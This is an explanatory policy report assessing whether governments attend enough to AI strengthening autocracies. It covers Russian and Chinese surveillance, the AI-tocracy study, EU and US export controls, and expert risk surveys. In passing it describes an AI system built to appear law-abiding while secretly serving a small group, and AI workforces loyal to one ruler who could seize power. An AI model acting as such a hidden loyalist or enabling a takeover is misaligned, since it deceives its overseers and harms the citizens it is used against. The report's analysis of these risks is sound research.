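# Whether governments are giving enough policy attention to the risk that AI empowers authoritarian regimes

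## What is the risk, and what would enough attention mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can help a government watch, censor and punish its own people. Software can search days of street video for one face, sort millions of private messages by their political content, or delete a post within seconds. In a democracy, courts, elections and a free press limit how officials can use these tools. Those limits are weak or absent in an authoritarian regime, or autocracy, where people cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections. Almost six billion people live in countries without such elections, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

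People disagree about whether governments give this risk enough attention, partly because they disagree about its size. Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, an introduction to a Carnegie Endowment essay collection, treat AI as a central tool of repression that has spread well beyond China, but add that it also helps citizens organise and expose corruption. Anastasopoulos, in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, accepts that digital surveillance chills speech and helps regimes find opponents, but doubts that it will let them predict and pre-empt dissent on a large scale. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, a commentary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), disputes that autocracies gain more from AI than democracies do in every respect.

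They also disagree about what counts as a response. A minister who warns about digital dictatorship, a parliament that restricts the sale of spyware and an official who blocks one shipment have all paid attention in some sense. A policy directed at an authoritarian state may also have little to do with how that state treats its people.

### Three forms of the risk

The most familiar worry is that AI will make existing autocracies stronger at home. Alexander Bastrykin, the head of Russia's Investigative Committee, has announced that biometric software lets investigators search terabytes of video quickly and identify hundreds of suspects. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* reports that the committee also uses AI to find people it suspects of "extremist" activity, a label a Russian court has applied to Alexei Navalny's organisation.

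Rulers have always needed censors, police officers and analysts, and have never been able to trust them fully. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, describes how more advanced AI might ease this problem by letting a ruler monitor subordinates more closely or replace them with machines. If a regime no longer needed soldiers to fire on a crowd, their refusal could not bring it down. The extreme case is authoritarian lock-in, in which an autocracy becomes so secure that the usual ways of ending it no longer work. Gunitsky doubts that rulers will reach that point soon, because they would depend on a few engineers to build and maintain the machines and would be unable to check the engineers' work. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, notes that today a camera can spot a protester, but a person who may shirk or defect still has to make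 the arrest.

Methods and tools can also spread from one state to another. Feldstein and Joshi write that in 2021 a small number of repressive states were the main users of AI for these purposes. Since then the cost of running advanced models has dropped sharply, and governments with less money and fewer skilled staff can now use them. On the index they use, average scores for digital repression (the use of surveillance, censorship, internet shutdowns, disinformation or similar means to control a population) rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. Much of what the index covers involves no AI, so the rise alone cannot show how much AI contributed. The tools can also come from democracies. Gunitsky points out that most authoritarian governments cannot build frontier systems and will have to rent them from abroad, as the United Arab Emirates is doing with a data centre that OpenAI and Oracle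 will operate.

Elected leaders may also use AI to escape democratic checks. Political scientists call it democratic backsliding when an elected government gradually weakens elections, courts, the press or other checks. Civil servants are one such check, since they can delay an improper order, leak it or refuse to carry it out. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, warns that leaders could use AI surveillance to identify and remove these people unless democracies create new legal protections. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a study by Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, considers a sudden seizure of power. It argues that even in an established democracy, a head of state could command an AI workforce loyal to one person. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, mentions tools already under development to help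 the US immigration agency ICE choose deportation targets. Such tools don't make a country an autocracy, but they raise the question of who can stop their misuse.

These forms call for different policies. A government has little influence over a foreign regime that builds its own surveillance software, but more over a company on its own soil that wants to sell such software abroad. If the threat is an elected leader at home, the remedies are domestic law, courts and legislatures, but the government that ought to pay attention may itself be the source of the danger. A country could therefore handle exports well but still handle the risk at home badly.

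### What counts as policy attention

Policy attention is what a government does about a problem. It has four levels: a mention, a stated aim, a binding measure, and money or enforcement.

A national AI strategy with one sentence about dictators and facial recognition only mentions the risk. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in scoring 684 US federal documents. A document gets a middling score for a risk if it spends no more than a few sentences on it and describes no specific remedy. The top score is for documents that set out measures with clear procedures. The collection includes proposals as well as enacted laws, so a bill that Congress never passed can get the top score.

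The European Union (EU) illustrates the remaining levels. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) states the aim of addressing the risk that buyers use cyber-surveillance items for "internal repression" or serious violations of human rights. The binding measure is the Dual-Use Regulation of 2021, which controls exports of products with both civilian and military or repressive uses. The licence figures show how it is enforced. Member states received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items in 2024, mostly for telecommunications interception systems. They issued 293 authorisations and 13 denials, compared with 20 denials the year before.

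Those 13 are hard to interpret, because companies may have learned not to apply for sales that officials would block, or officials may be lenient. Human Rights Watch has criticised the way the EU publishes the data, because member states list the types of technology and the destination countries separately, so outsiders cannot work out which technology went where (Quartz, 2026). A rule can therefore reach the third level while outsiders can see little of the fourth.

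### Competition framing and targeted measures

Suppose a government bans the sale of AI chips, the processors used to train and run large AI models, to a rival country because the rival's military would use them to design weapons. It also refuses an export licence for a facial-recognition system because the buyer is a police force that jails dissidents. Both decisions restrict technology going to an autocracy, but the chip ban reflects competition framing, which treats AI chiefly as a contest between countries for economic, technical or military advantage. The refused licence is a targeted measure, meaning it is designed to stop AI from serving political repression or to help the people subjected to it.

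US export law tests both what goods would do for a foreign military and what the buyer would do with them to people within reach. An export control requires exporters to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technology abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides on many of these licences. Under the rules in force in 2019, the bureau presumed it would refuse a licence for goods that would make "a direct and significant contribution" to the military capabilities of China or Russia. Under a separate crime-control rule, it generally favours approval unless there is civil disorder in the destination or a risk that the buyer will use the items to violate human rights.

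A military test and a human rights test often lead to the same decision, and a chip ban aimed at a rival's army may well slow its secret police too. But that benefit is a by-product, and it would end if the two governments settled their differences and lifted the ban, even if the rival kept its dissidents in jail. The military test would also give little reason to block a sale to a friendly monarchy that poses no threat to the exporter but locks up its critics. A human rights test would flag that sale, along with sales to allies that a government might prefer not to offend.

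One shipment can face both tests. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy*, an exporter gets a licence only if the application passes every licensing policy that applies to it. The two tests therefore differ in their purpose and in the question officials have to answer, and one law may contain both tests.

Framing AI as a competition with autocracies can also work against safeguards at home. According to SCRIPTS, a Berlin research cluster, the political scientist Anita Gohdes, who studies digital repression, said at a discussion in Berlin that people in Silicon Valley play the "China card" against regulation. If beating an autocracy becomes the overriding goal, limits on a country's own government and companies start to look like a handicap.

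### Three standards for "enough"

One measure of enough attention is whether a government's effort is proportionate to the size of the risk. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, cite the international risk-management standard ISO 31000 for this principle. It advises organisations to weight each possible harm by its likelihood and divide their effort accordingly. For example, a one-in-ten chance of losing $100 billion would count as an expected loss of $10 billion.

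Numbers for this risk are hard to find. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 AI experts to judge 24 risks over several rounds, with anonymous feedback in between. For "power centralization", the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 at 18% on average (95% confidence interval about 12% to 25%) if governments and organisations took no new AI-specific precautions. Catastrophic meant, for instance, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". These estimates are opinions, and the category covers companies that grow too powerful as well as states. The researchers wonder whether lock-in is as severe as a million deaths or closer to a hundred million. A five-year horizon also leaves out most of the harm from a regime that lasts for generations. The 18% estimate is a reason to take the risk seriously,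 but it isn't enough to set a budget.

A second, less demanding standard is to compare the attention governments give to AI-enabled authoritarianism with the attention they give to other AI risks. When Saeri and colleagues asked the experts to pick their three greatest concerns, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% power centralization, and 22.1% disinformation and influence, a category that also covers surveillance and automated censorship. On those figures, a government with a large programme against AI-designed weapons and nothing on the other two would need to justify the difference. The order depends on the question, though. Disinformation and influence came third among the experts' concerns but was not among the five risks they rated most severe. Another weakness of this standard is that a government can meet it by neglecting every risk equally.

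The last standard is whether more effort, such as one more official, law or million dollars, would achieve anything. By this standard, a smaller risk with a cheap, unused remedy may deserve more extra spending than a large risk that nothing works against. 80,000 Hours, which judges problems by their scale, neglectedness and solvability, reports that only a few dozen people work on AI-enabled concentration of power. It concludes that so few people have tried anything that nobody yet knows what works, and it warns that badly executed plans could backfire. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) argues that mainstream machine-learning research gives limited attention to technical safeguards such as differential privacy, a way of drawing statistics from data without exposing any one person.

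Expert estimates in the Delphi study offer a rough hint that effort would reduce the risk. The experts expected practical, cost-effective precautions to cut the chance of a catastrophe from power centralization from 18% to 11%, and the chance of one from weapons and cyberattacks from 21% to 12%. But each expert had to imagine the precautions, so the figures support acting in general without showing which measures would work.

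The same policy can be enough by one standard and too little by another. Suppose a country spends $20 million a year on checking exports of surveillance software, and about the same on each other AI risk that its advisers consider equally serious. It spends enough by comparison with those other risks. If the harm at stake runs to billions of dollars a year and better funding could prevent much of it, the country spends too little in proportion to the harm. Now suppose that any police force it turns away can buy an equivalent product from another country within a month. Doubling the inspection budget would then achieve almost nothing, so by the marginal standard the country already spends enough on inspections. It might still spend far too little on persuading other suppliers to adopt the same rule, or on tools that help people evade surveillance. People who argue about whether governments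 do "enough" often have different standards in mind, and stating those standards would resolve some of their disagreement.

### What outsiders cannot see

An intelligence agency may be secretly tracking how a foreign regime uses AI against dissidents, or disrupting the company that supplies the regime, and no public strategy or budget line would show this. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that their collection may lack classified papers on national security. A lack of public evidence is therefore a weaker sign of neglect for this risk than for, say, bias in hiring software, which regulators mostly handle in the open. But citizens also cannot give a government credit for work that nobody can check.

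General laws cause a different problem, because they may cover the risk without naming AI. The US crime-control list, for example, includes fingerprint analysers and computer voice stress analysers (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Amendment to Licensing Policy for Items Controlled for Crime Control Reasons* (2020) extended human rights considerations to licence reviews for goods controlled for nearly any other reason. A search for documents about AI could miss both rules, and Hung and colleagues' collection leaves out most such laws. They warn that a risk with little coverage in AI documents may still be governed, and that extensive coverage does not prove good governance. A fair assessment therefore also has to examine the powers governments already hold and whether officials use them.

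## How does AI help autocrats keep power, and how strong is the evidence?

Autocrats depend on other people to find opponents, censor what the public reads, monitor officials and, as a last resort, use force. AI already helps with finding opponents and censorship, and it may come to do more of the monitoring and fighting. The evidence that AI helps is strongest where police search for people they already know about, and weakest for the idea that it could make a regime permanent.

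### Finding dissidents

AI surveillance systems gather data from cameras, phones, banks and social media platforms and convert it into a form that computers can search. The software turns a face into a string of numbers to compare with photographs in an identity database, or scores a message for political content. If it finds a match or a score passes a set limit, it alerts an officer, who decides what to do. Feldstein and Joshi list private messages, bank records, location data and drone footage among the material that security agents can now search much faster than by hand.

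Russian police have used such a system to find particular people, and the cases are well documented. Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases and found that security cameras and facial recognition played a part in hundreds of arrests, according to a 2023 article in a series with the Human Rights Foundation. The police first used the technology to identify people who had joined demonstrations. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, they began to intercept people before they could demonstrate. Court files are better evidence than an official's boast about terabytes of video, because they record individual arrests. They can't show how many people stayed at home because they expected the same treatment.

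Finding opponents whom nobody yet suspects is much harder, and Anastasopoulos and his co-author Jie (Jason) Lian use simple arithmetic to explain why. Suppose a city of a million people contains ten real threats to the regime, and a model judges 99% of threats and 99% of harmless people correctly. It will probably catch all ten. It will also flag 1% of everyone else, or about 10,000 people. The share of flagged people who are real threats is then

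(0.99 × 10) ÷ (0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 999,990) ≈ 0.001

or one in a thousand. Officials can raise the score at which the system flags someone, but then they miss more real opponents. If they lower it, they harass more innocent people and make new enemies. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma and argue that better AI cannot remove it.

The trade-off is real, but its size depends on the error rate. If the model wrongly flagged one harmless person in 100,000 instead of one in 100, the same city would produce about ten false alarms alongside the ten real ones, which most police forces could tolerate. A second system could also read the 10,000 files before any officer saw them, which gets more practical as advanced models become cheaper to run.

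Some regimes may not mind the false alarms, because a government that wants to frighten a whole community has little need for precision. In Xinjiang, a region in western China, the authorities combine biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores to control the Uyghur population. PRIO counts Xinjiang among the places where digital control works as intended.

Anastasopoulos and Lian raise two other objections that are harder to solve with better engineering. Once people know what the system looks for, they wear masks, leave their phones at home or invent code words, and the model's training data no longer match their behavior. Officials also feed the system numbers that suit them. A local office has a reason to suppress alerts if Beijing demands stability and to inflate them if it demands vigilance, and the companies that sell the software have reasons to overstate its reliability.

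Their main example is the health code that China used during the covid pandemic. An app gave each person a green, yellow or red status, and a red code could confine someone to their home. Some people received red codes by mistake and had no workable way to appeal. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest about a local banking scandal. That November, anger at the lockdowns set off protests in several cities, where people held up blank sheets of paper. On 7 December the government announced its biggest easing of the rules since the pandemic began.

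Anastasopoulos and Lian read this as a cycle in which a regime tightens its thresholds too far and then abruptly loosens them. The example only partly fits, because people were protesting against lockdowns, which are a burden with or without an algorithm. The Henan episode also suggests how useful such a switch can be to an official who wants to keep a crowd from gathering.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

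Arrests show that the police use the technology, but they don't show whether it reduces unrest. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested this in *AI-tocracy* with data from China. They collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, and almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. In 28,023 of the contracts, police and other security agencies bought from companies that make facial-recognition AI.

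They began by asking whether the police buy more of this AI after unrest. For each prefecture (an administrative area below the province) and each quarter of the year, they estimated

AI purchases next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + controls

where the controls account for lasting differences between prefectures, nationwide changes over time, and local conditions such as income, population and tax revenue. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much a quantity varies, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.20 standard deviations.

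Something else, such as fast economic growth, might cause both unrest and purchases, so the researchers looked only at the part of unrest that they could predict from the weather on days when people were also protesting elsewhere in China. A thunderstorm can keep a crowd at home, but it has no obvious effect on what the police buy months later. The effect was larger by this method, between 0.35 and 0.38. But the method divides the data at random, and when the researchers repeated it with 100 different divisions, the median estimate was 0.24. The lower figure is safer to rely on, and it still shows that police buy AI in response to unrest.

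It is harder to find out whether the purchases work. Police buy AI where people protest, so a plain comparison of places with more and less AI could make it look as if AI caused protests. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether the same protest-friendly weather led to less unrest in places where the police already owned more AI:

unrest = β₁ × AI stock + β₂ × weather + β₃ × (weather × AI stock) + controls

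A negative β₃ means that AI weakens the link between favourable weather and unrest. With all the controls in place, a one-standard-deviation improvement in protest weather raised unrest by 0.95 standard deviations in a prefecture with an average stock of AI (β₂ = 0.95). Where the AI stock was one standard deviation higher, the same weather raised unrest by 0.68 standard deviations, a reduction of about a quarter (β₃ = −0.27). Where the police had bought high-resolution cameras as well as the software, the weather's effect fell by at least half. Cameras without the software made no clear difference.

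AI for hospitals, schools and public banks doesn't show the same pattern as AI for the police. It should if the explanation were simply that well-run prefectures buy more technology and also have fewer protests. The researchers also looked for signs that past unrest by itself changed how people responded to the weather, and found none.

The estimate that AI reduced the effect of protest weather by a quarter is still imprecise. The standard error of β₃ implies a 95% range from about −0.51 to −0.02, so AI might have halved the effect or hardly changed it. In average weather, a larger stock of AI was associated with almost no difference in unrest. If the estimate is right, AI helps the regime mainly when people are ready to protest.

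The unrest data come from news reports about China, which censors its press. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not suppressed reports of local unrest, and that protests, demands and threats show similar patterns even though they differ in political sensitivity. The data also end before today's language models existed and cover only one country, whose police force is unusually well equipped. Beraja and colleagues do not think China owes its political stability mainly to AI "(yet)".

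They also studied the companies. Firms that won their first police contract after a period of high unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 48.6%. Some of the extra products were for commercial customers, and the firms became three times as likely to start exporting. Repression in one country can therefore help pay for technology that other governments buy.

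### Censorship and propaganda

Automated censorship uses many of the same methods as surveillance. Software scans posts for words, images or topics that officials have banned, then deletes or hides matching posts or sends them to a human reviewer. This works well when the banned material has predictable features. In China, private platforms do much of the censoring under state supervision. The state also has a say in what platforms show the public. Since March 2022, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has required platforms to register any recommendation system that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, and to report changes to it.

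The more a government represses people, the less they reveal, and the less its AI can learn from them. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reproduces the abstract of a study that calls this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma". Using an AI experiment and a dataset on Chinese censorship, the researcher found that censorship software became less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression beforehand. The loss was greater in a crisis, when people suddenly said what they thought. More data of the same kind did not easily solve the problem.

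This is a serious problem for a ruler, since censorship matters most in a crisis. But the problem may be smaller now than in 2023. A language model trained on text from many countries can already recognize criticism of a government, so it may depend less on examples that citizens are too frightened to supply, a possibility the study does not rule out.

Surveillance can also silence people who aren't being watched, because they can't tell whether they are. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the panopticon bluff, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one unseen guard could be watching any inmate at any moment. They argue that the bluff leaves rulers badly informed, because citizens who pretend to be loyal hide how angry they are, and that the pretence may collapse once people see the system fail. The argument is plausible, but it's hard to tell how much silence AI adds. A person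 who decides against writing a post leaves no record, and would often have kept quiet in an autocracy without AI.

There is less evidence that AI propaganda changes minds. PRIO argues that Chinese citizens increasingly struggle to tell reliable information from state propaganda, but it does not measure this. It also suggests that heavy censorship may lower trust in the government, because when a popular post suddenly vanishes, people learn that officials want to hide something.

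### Watching officials

Autocrats also have to worry about the people who work for them. A talented general can win wars but is well placed to lead a coup. Rulers have therefore tended to promote people for loyalty over talent, which has left them with governments that make poor decisions and handle crises badly. Political scientists call this the loyalty-competence trade-off. *The AI Autocrat*, a Foreign Affairs article by Gunitsky and Schneier (2026), argues that AI could ease this trade-off by monitoring officials more closely or replacing them outright, because a ruler would no longer have to choose between a capable state and a loyal one.

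Traditional monitoring relies on informants, who may lie to protect a friend or ruin a rival. Software can compare records that officials can't easily falsify all at once, and flag a sudden change in someone's spending or meetings. Gunitsky gives the example of China's Zero Trust system, which compared records from over 150 state databases and flagged 8,700 officials for suspected corruption, such as embezzlement or nepotism. The officials under scrutiny objected, and in 2019 local governments began to withdraw the system.

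Zero Trust is good evidence that software can monitor a bureaucracy on a large scale. It is weaker evidence that a ruler can use such software to stay in power, because corruption is different from disloyalty. Many rulers let loyal officials steal, and an official planning a coup may keep honest accounts. Zero Trust's withdrawal also shows that officials can get a monitoring system switched off as long as the government still depends on their work.

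Better monitoring would not guarantee better information either. If local officials already adjust their reports to please Beijing, a system that combines those reports will reproduce the distortion, and rulers may trust the result more because it is a precise score. Zero Trust avoided part of this problem by comparing many databases, but whoever maintains the databases can still alter them.

### Replacing people with machines

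In March 2022, two weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Russian television editor Marina Ovsyannikova walked onto the set of the evening news with a sign that told viewers not to believe propaganda. A computer-generated newsreader would not stage such a protest, and in October 2024 Margarita Simonyan, who runs the state network RT, told an interviewer that a growing number of its anchors were not real people. She has also pointed out that they need no salary and the police won't search their homes.

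Newsreaders are relatively easy to replace, since they mostly read out what others have written. Some governments have larger plans. Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials, and in 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. These announcements don't show that either government fears disloyal officials, since governments may also make them to impress investors or to cut the cost of routine work such as processing permits and tax returns.

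The Chinese police data provide some evidence that AI replaces officers in practice. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired significantly fewer people a year after they bought AI. A larger share of the new recruits worked at desks and a smaller share on patrol. The software seems to have replaced some officers and increased the need for others who could interpret its output.

Gunitsky and Schneier think this shift creates a new danger for rulers. They compare the engineers who run a regime's AI with the Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperors' bodyguards, who came to decide who would be emperor. An engineer could lower the quality of a camera feed, change which threats the system reports or delay an alert by a few hours, which could decide the outcome of a rebellion. A ruler without technical training might never notice the tampering.

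Gunitsky cites Russia's treatment of its technology workers as evidence that regimes already know this. When many of them fled in 2022, the government offered those who stayed deferments from military service and cheaper mortgages, and exempted their employers from taxes. The policy shows that these workers are hard to replace, but not that the Kremlin fears they will betray it, since any country at war and under sanctions would want to keep its programmers. A ruler could also reduce the danger by having rival teams check each other's work, much as autocrats have long split their security services. That would sacrifice some efficiency, and the teams might still collude.

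### Repression and protest across countries

Evidence about individual tools and places does not show whether AI has made autocracies stronger in general, but the Carnegie figures cover many countries. Between 2021 and 2025, the average score for digital repression rose from 0.12 to 0.16, and the number of countries above the mean rose from 86 to 91. Scores rose in China, Russia, North Korea, Turkmenistan and Myanmar, and also in some countries that had previously scored low, including the United States, Argentina and Italy. Feldstein and Joshi conclude that the spread of AI is "undoubtedly" a big factor.

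The index cannot isolate the effect of AI, because a government can raise its score without using any, for instance by ordering a few phone companies to shut down the internet. Russia went to war in 2022, and Myanmar's generals have been fighting an insurgency since their coup in 2021, so both governments also had reasons unrelated to AI to tighten control. To measure AI's effect, a researcher would need to compare countries that adopted a particular tool with similar countries that didn't, before and after the adoption.

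The count of countries adds little. If Carnegie compares each country with that year's average, the number above average depends on how the scores are spread out, and it could rise even while repression fell. The rise in the average score is more informative, but a change of 0.04 is hard to interpret without knowing how much a typical country's score changes from year to year.

Autocracies have also been lasting longer. Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright found that the typical dictatorship ruled for about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and for nearly 25 years since then, according to Democracy Digest. They link the increase to digital technology, but it began in 2000, long before police could use facial recognition on a city's cameras, so AI can explain at most a small part of it. They published their findings in 2020, so the figure of nearly 25 years must include many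 regimes that took power before digital tools spread.

Protest trends in China are hard to interpret. PRIO notes that the China Dissent Monitor, a project that records protests, has counted more and more incidents even as surveillance has grown. People continue to protest over wage theft, land seizures and pollution. This increase and the findings of Beraja and colleagues can both be true, because unrest may rise as more workers go unpaid and still be lower than it would have been without the cameras. PRIO itself allows that surveillance may suppress some dissent. Still, AI has not ended protest in China, the country that has invested most heavily in preventing it.

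Protesters also use technology. In Nepal and Bangladesh, young people organised with smartphones and social media and forced their leaders from office. Feldstein and Joshi credit new channels of communication with helping voters remove an increasingly autocratic government in Hungary. Most of this has little to do with AI. *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders*, in the Journal of Democracy, describes activists learning to use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to make up for their smaller numbers. Anastasopoulos and Lian, who want democracies to support such work, concede that governments have far more money and staff to devote to AI than their opponents do.

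PRIO expects AI to matter most in countries that are only partly autocratic. China spent decades building a network of neighbourhood committees, local police stations and informants before it added AI. A government without such a network can now buy parts of a surveillance system ready-made. If PRIO is right, studies of China may underestimate the effect elsewhere, since AI adds less to a state that could already watch its people closely. But software that depends on good records and trained police may achieve little in a country that has neither. PRIO presents no before-and-after comparison of countries that bought these systems, so its argument is reasonable but untested.

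### Could an autocracy become permanent?

Authoritarian lock-in is a forecast, since no regime has achieved it. An early version of the argument appears in Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016), which says that leaders normally stay in power by rewarding the people who put them there, but a leader who could cheaply and reliably oppress those people with machines would no longer need to reward them. Forethought adds that AI workers could replace strikers, and that a ruler could eventually replace even loyal supporters.

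AI could make an autocracy permanent only if machines could use force against the population without the help of soldiers and police, nobody inside the regime was able to betray the ruler, and no foreign government or company had enough influence to bring the regime down. These conditions would also have to last, perhaps for generations.

Protests are only one of the ways autocracies fall. *1984 finally has arrived*, by Kling, quotes a count by Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright of 44 autocracies that fell between 2000 and 2017. Protests removed ten of them, and 19 lost power through elections. An AI system that could break up every demonstration would still leave a ruler exposed to a lost election or a coup, unless it also gave the ruler control over the people who count the votes and command the troops.

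The evidence is weakest for automated force. As Lian emphasises, people still make the arrests. Iran installed AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke the dress code, and many women went on breaking it. In January 2026 millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived by using live ammunition and with help from foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. The cameras did not prevent the uprising, and the government needed thousands of people willing to shoot. This evidence is limited to the technology Iran had in 2026, and does not rule out that armed drones or robots could do the same work later.

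Partial evidence suggests that AI can reduce the number of potential defectors. Zero Trust exposed thousands of officials, and Chinese police departments hired fewer people after buying AI. But the engineers who run these systems still have power. Gunitsky expects that to last for the foreseeable future, though he mentions a prominent AI researcher who is convinced that the systems will soon run themselves. If that researcher is right, the engineers will lose much of their leverage, and this obstacle to lock-in could disappear faster than the others.

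A ruler who used AI to replace officials who might defect would then have to trust the AI. Forethought warns that someone could build an AI system that appears to obey the law but secretly serves a small group, and it considers the leaders of AI projects the greatest risk. A dictator who bought such a system might be relying on software that had been loyal to someone else from the start.

Most autocracies are also exposed to outside pressure because they have to rent advanced AI from abroad. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched the models off for every customer until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. A regime that had handed its police work to those models would have lost them overnight. Gunitsky observes that rulers have accepted such dependence before. In 2011 the crown prince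 of Abu Dhabi paid an American businessman's company half a billion dollars to build a foreign battalion that could put down revolts, since foreign soldiers have fewer ties to the local population.

China is in a stronger position because its own companies build advanced models. Some of these, such as DeepSeek and Qwen, are open, so other governments can download them. A foreign supplier cannot switch off a model that a regime runs on its own computers, although the regime still needs chips and skilled people to keep it running.

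## How often do government AI documents address this risk?

Nobody seems to have counted how many government documents discuss AI's value to authoritarian regimes. In the closest study, from September 2026, Hung and colleagues used a language model to score 684 US federal documents on whether they discuss each of 24 AI risks. Competition comes up often, surveillance and disinformation less often, and the concentration of power hardly ever. None of the 24 categories quite matches the risk that AI strengthens autocracies, though, so the counts are only a rough guide to how often the documents address it.

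### How the count works

The documents come from the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA), a collection of laws, regulations and standards that deal directly with AI, maintained by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). AGORA holds most federal AI laws and regulations enacted or proposed since 2020, most executive orders from the same period, and some other agency papers. Hung and colleagues kept the federal documents whose last major step, such as introduction or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026.

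The scores come from a larger project by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which classifies more than 1,000 AGORA documents by the risks, industries and organisations they cover. A language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each document's coverage of each risk as none, minimal (a brief mention) or good (specific measures with clear procedures). To count as covering a risk, a document has to address the risk itself. For example, a bill that creates an oversight office doesn't count as covering "governance failure" unless it explains how oversight might fail.

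Hung and colleagues then calculated two figures for each risk:

breadth = documents that mention the risk ÷ all 684 documents

depth = documents with good coverage ÷ documents that mention the risk

"Competitive dynamics" appears in 251 documents (36.7% of the total), but only 41 of those (16.3%) give it good coverage. "Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale", which also includes automated censorship and propaganda, appears in 130 documents (19.0%), and 50 of those (38.5%) give it good coverage. Federal documents mention competition almost twice as often as surveillance and disinformation, but more of them describe specific measures against the latter.

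"Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" appears in 21 documents (3.1%), and just one gives it good coverage. Only three of the 24 risks come up less often: the welfare of AI systems (no documents), harmful interactions between AI agents (nine), and the devaluation of human work and creativity (16).

Between 130 and 151 documents, or 19% to 22% of the total, mention at least one of the two categories closest to AI-enabled authoritarianism, and 50 or 51, about 7% of the total, describe measures in any detail. The first figure is a range because some of the 21 documents on power centralization may also be among the 130 that mention surveillance or disinformation.

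### How severe do experts think these risks are?

The MIT group also ran the survey of 272 AI experts by Saeri and colleagues. The survey used the same 24 risks, so we can compare what worries experts with what federal documents discuss. It followed the Delphi method, in which repeated rounds with anonymous feedback let people learn from each other's arguments without deferring to the most senior person. The experts gave their first ratings and reasons in September 2025. In October and November they saw charts of everyone's ratings along with unsigned comments, and could revise their own ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Experts rated the severity only of risks they knew about, and 80 listed power centralization as an area of expertise.

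For each risk, an expert spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). The severity score is the average level, weighted by those points:

severity = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + 4 × p₄ + 5 × p₅

where p₁ is the chance of negligible harm, p₂ the chance of minor harm, and so on. An expert who thought all five levels equally likely would give a severity of 3.0.

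The researchers described each level for ten kinds of harm, from deaths to lost privacy. Under "democratic norms", level 3 is systematic voter suppression, level 4 is the breakdown of democratic institutions and "authoritarian takeover", and level 5 is "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". Under privacy, level 5 includes a total surveillance state. On this scale, a dictator who seized one country would cause severe harm, but the harm would be catastrophic only if the regime became locked in or caused some other disaster.

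Power centralization was among the five risks rated most severe, with a score of 3.47. The table lists all five with their federal document counts.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage | Severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 123 (18.0%) | 40 | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 (36.7%) | 41 | 3.49 | 16.6% |
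| Weapons and cyberattacks | 112 (16.4%) | 48 | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralization | 21 (3.1%) | 1 | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 91 (13.3%) | 25 | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The count for weapons is uncertain because an appendix to the study by Hung and colleagues swaps the definitions of "weapons and cyberattacks" and "fraud and scams". If the scores are also swapped, the correct count is 160 documents rather than 112.

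That hardly affects the main contrast. The experts thought power centralization was about as severe as the other four risks, yet even false information comes up in more than four times as many documents. The gap would close only if the model had found 21 documents about power centralization and missed another 70.

The order of the five risks means little, since only 0.05 points separate the first from the last. The 18.0% chance of catastrophe is also imprecise and may be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do, and that experts who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts. But those biases would probably inflate the estimates for the other risks too, so they are more a reason to distrust the 18% as a forecast than to think power centralization is less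 severe than the other risks.

Hung and colleagues compare coverage with experts' views of how vulnerable each part of the economy is, not with severity. They suggest that power centralization gets little coverage because it raises questions of values and fairness that lawmakers find hard to agree on.

The comparison could also make the federal government look more neglectful than it is. The experts judged the danger to the whole world as of late 2025, while many of the documents are several years older. A government may have good reason to write less about a severe problem that it can do little to solve.

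### Do the categories fit the question?

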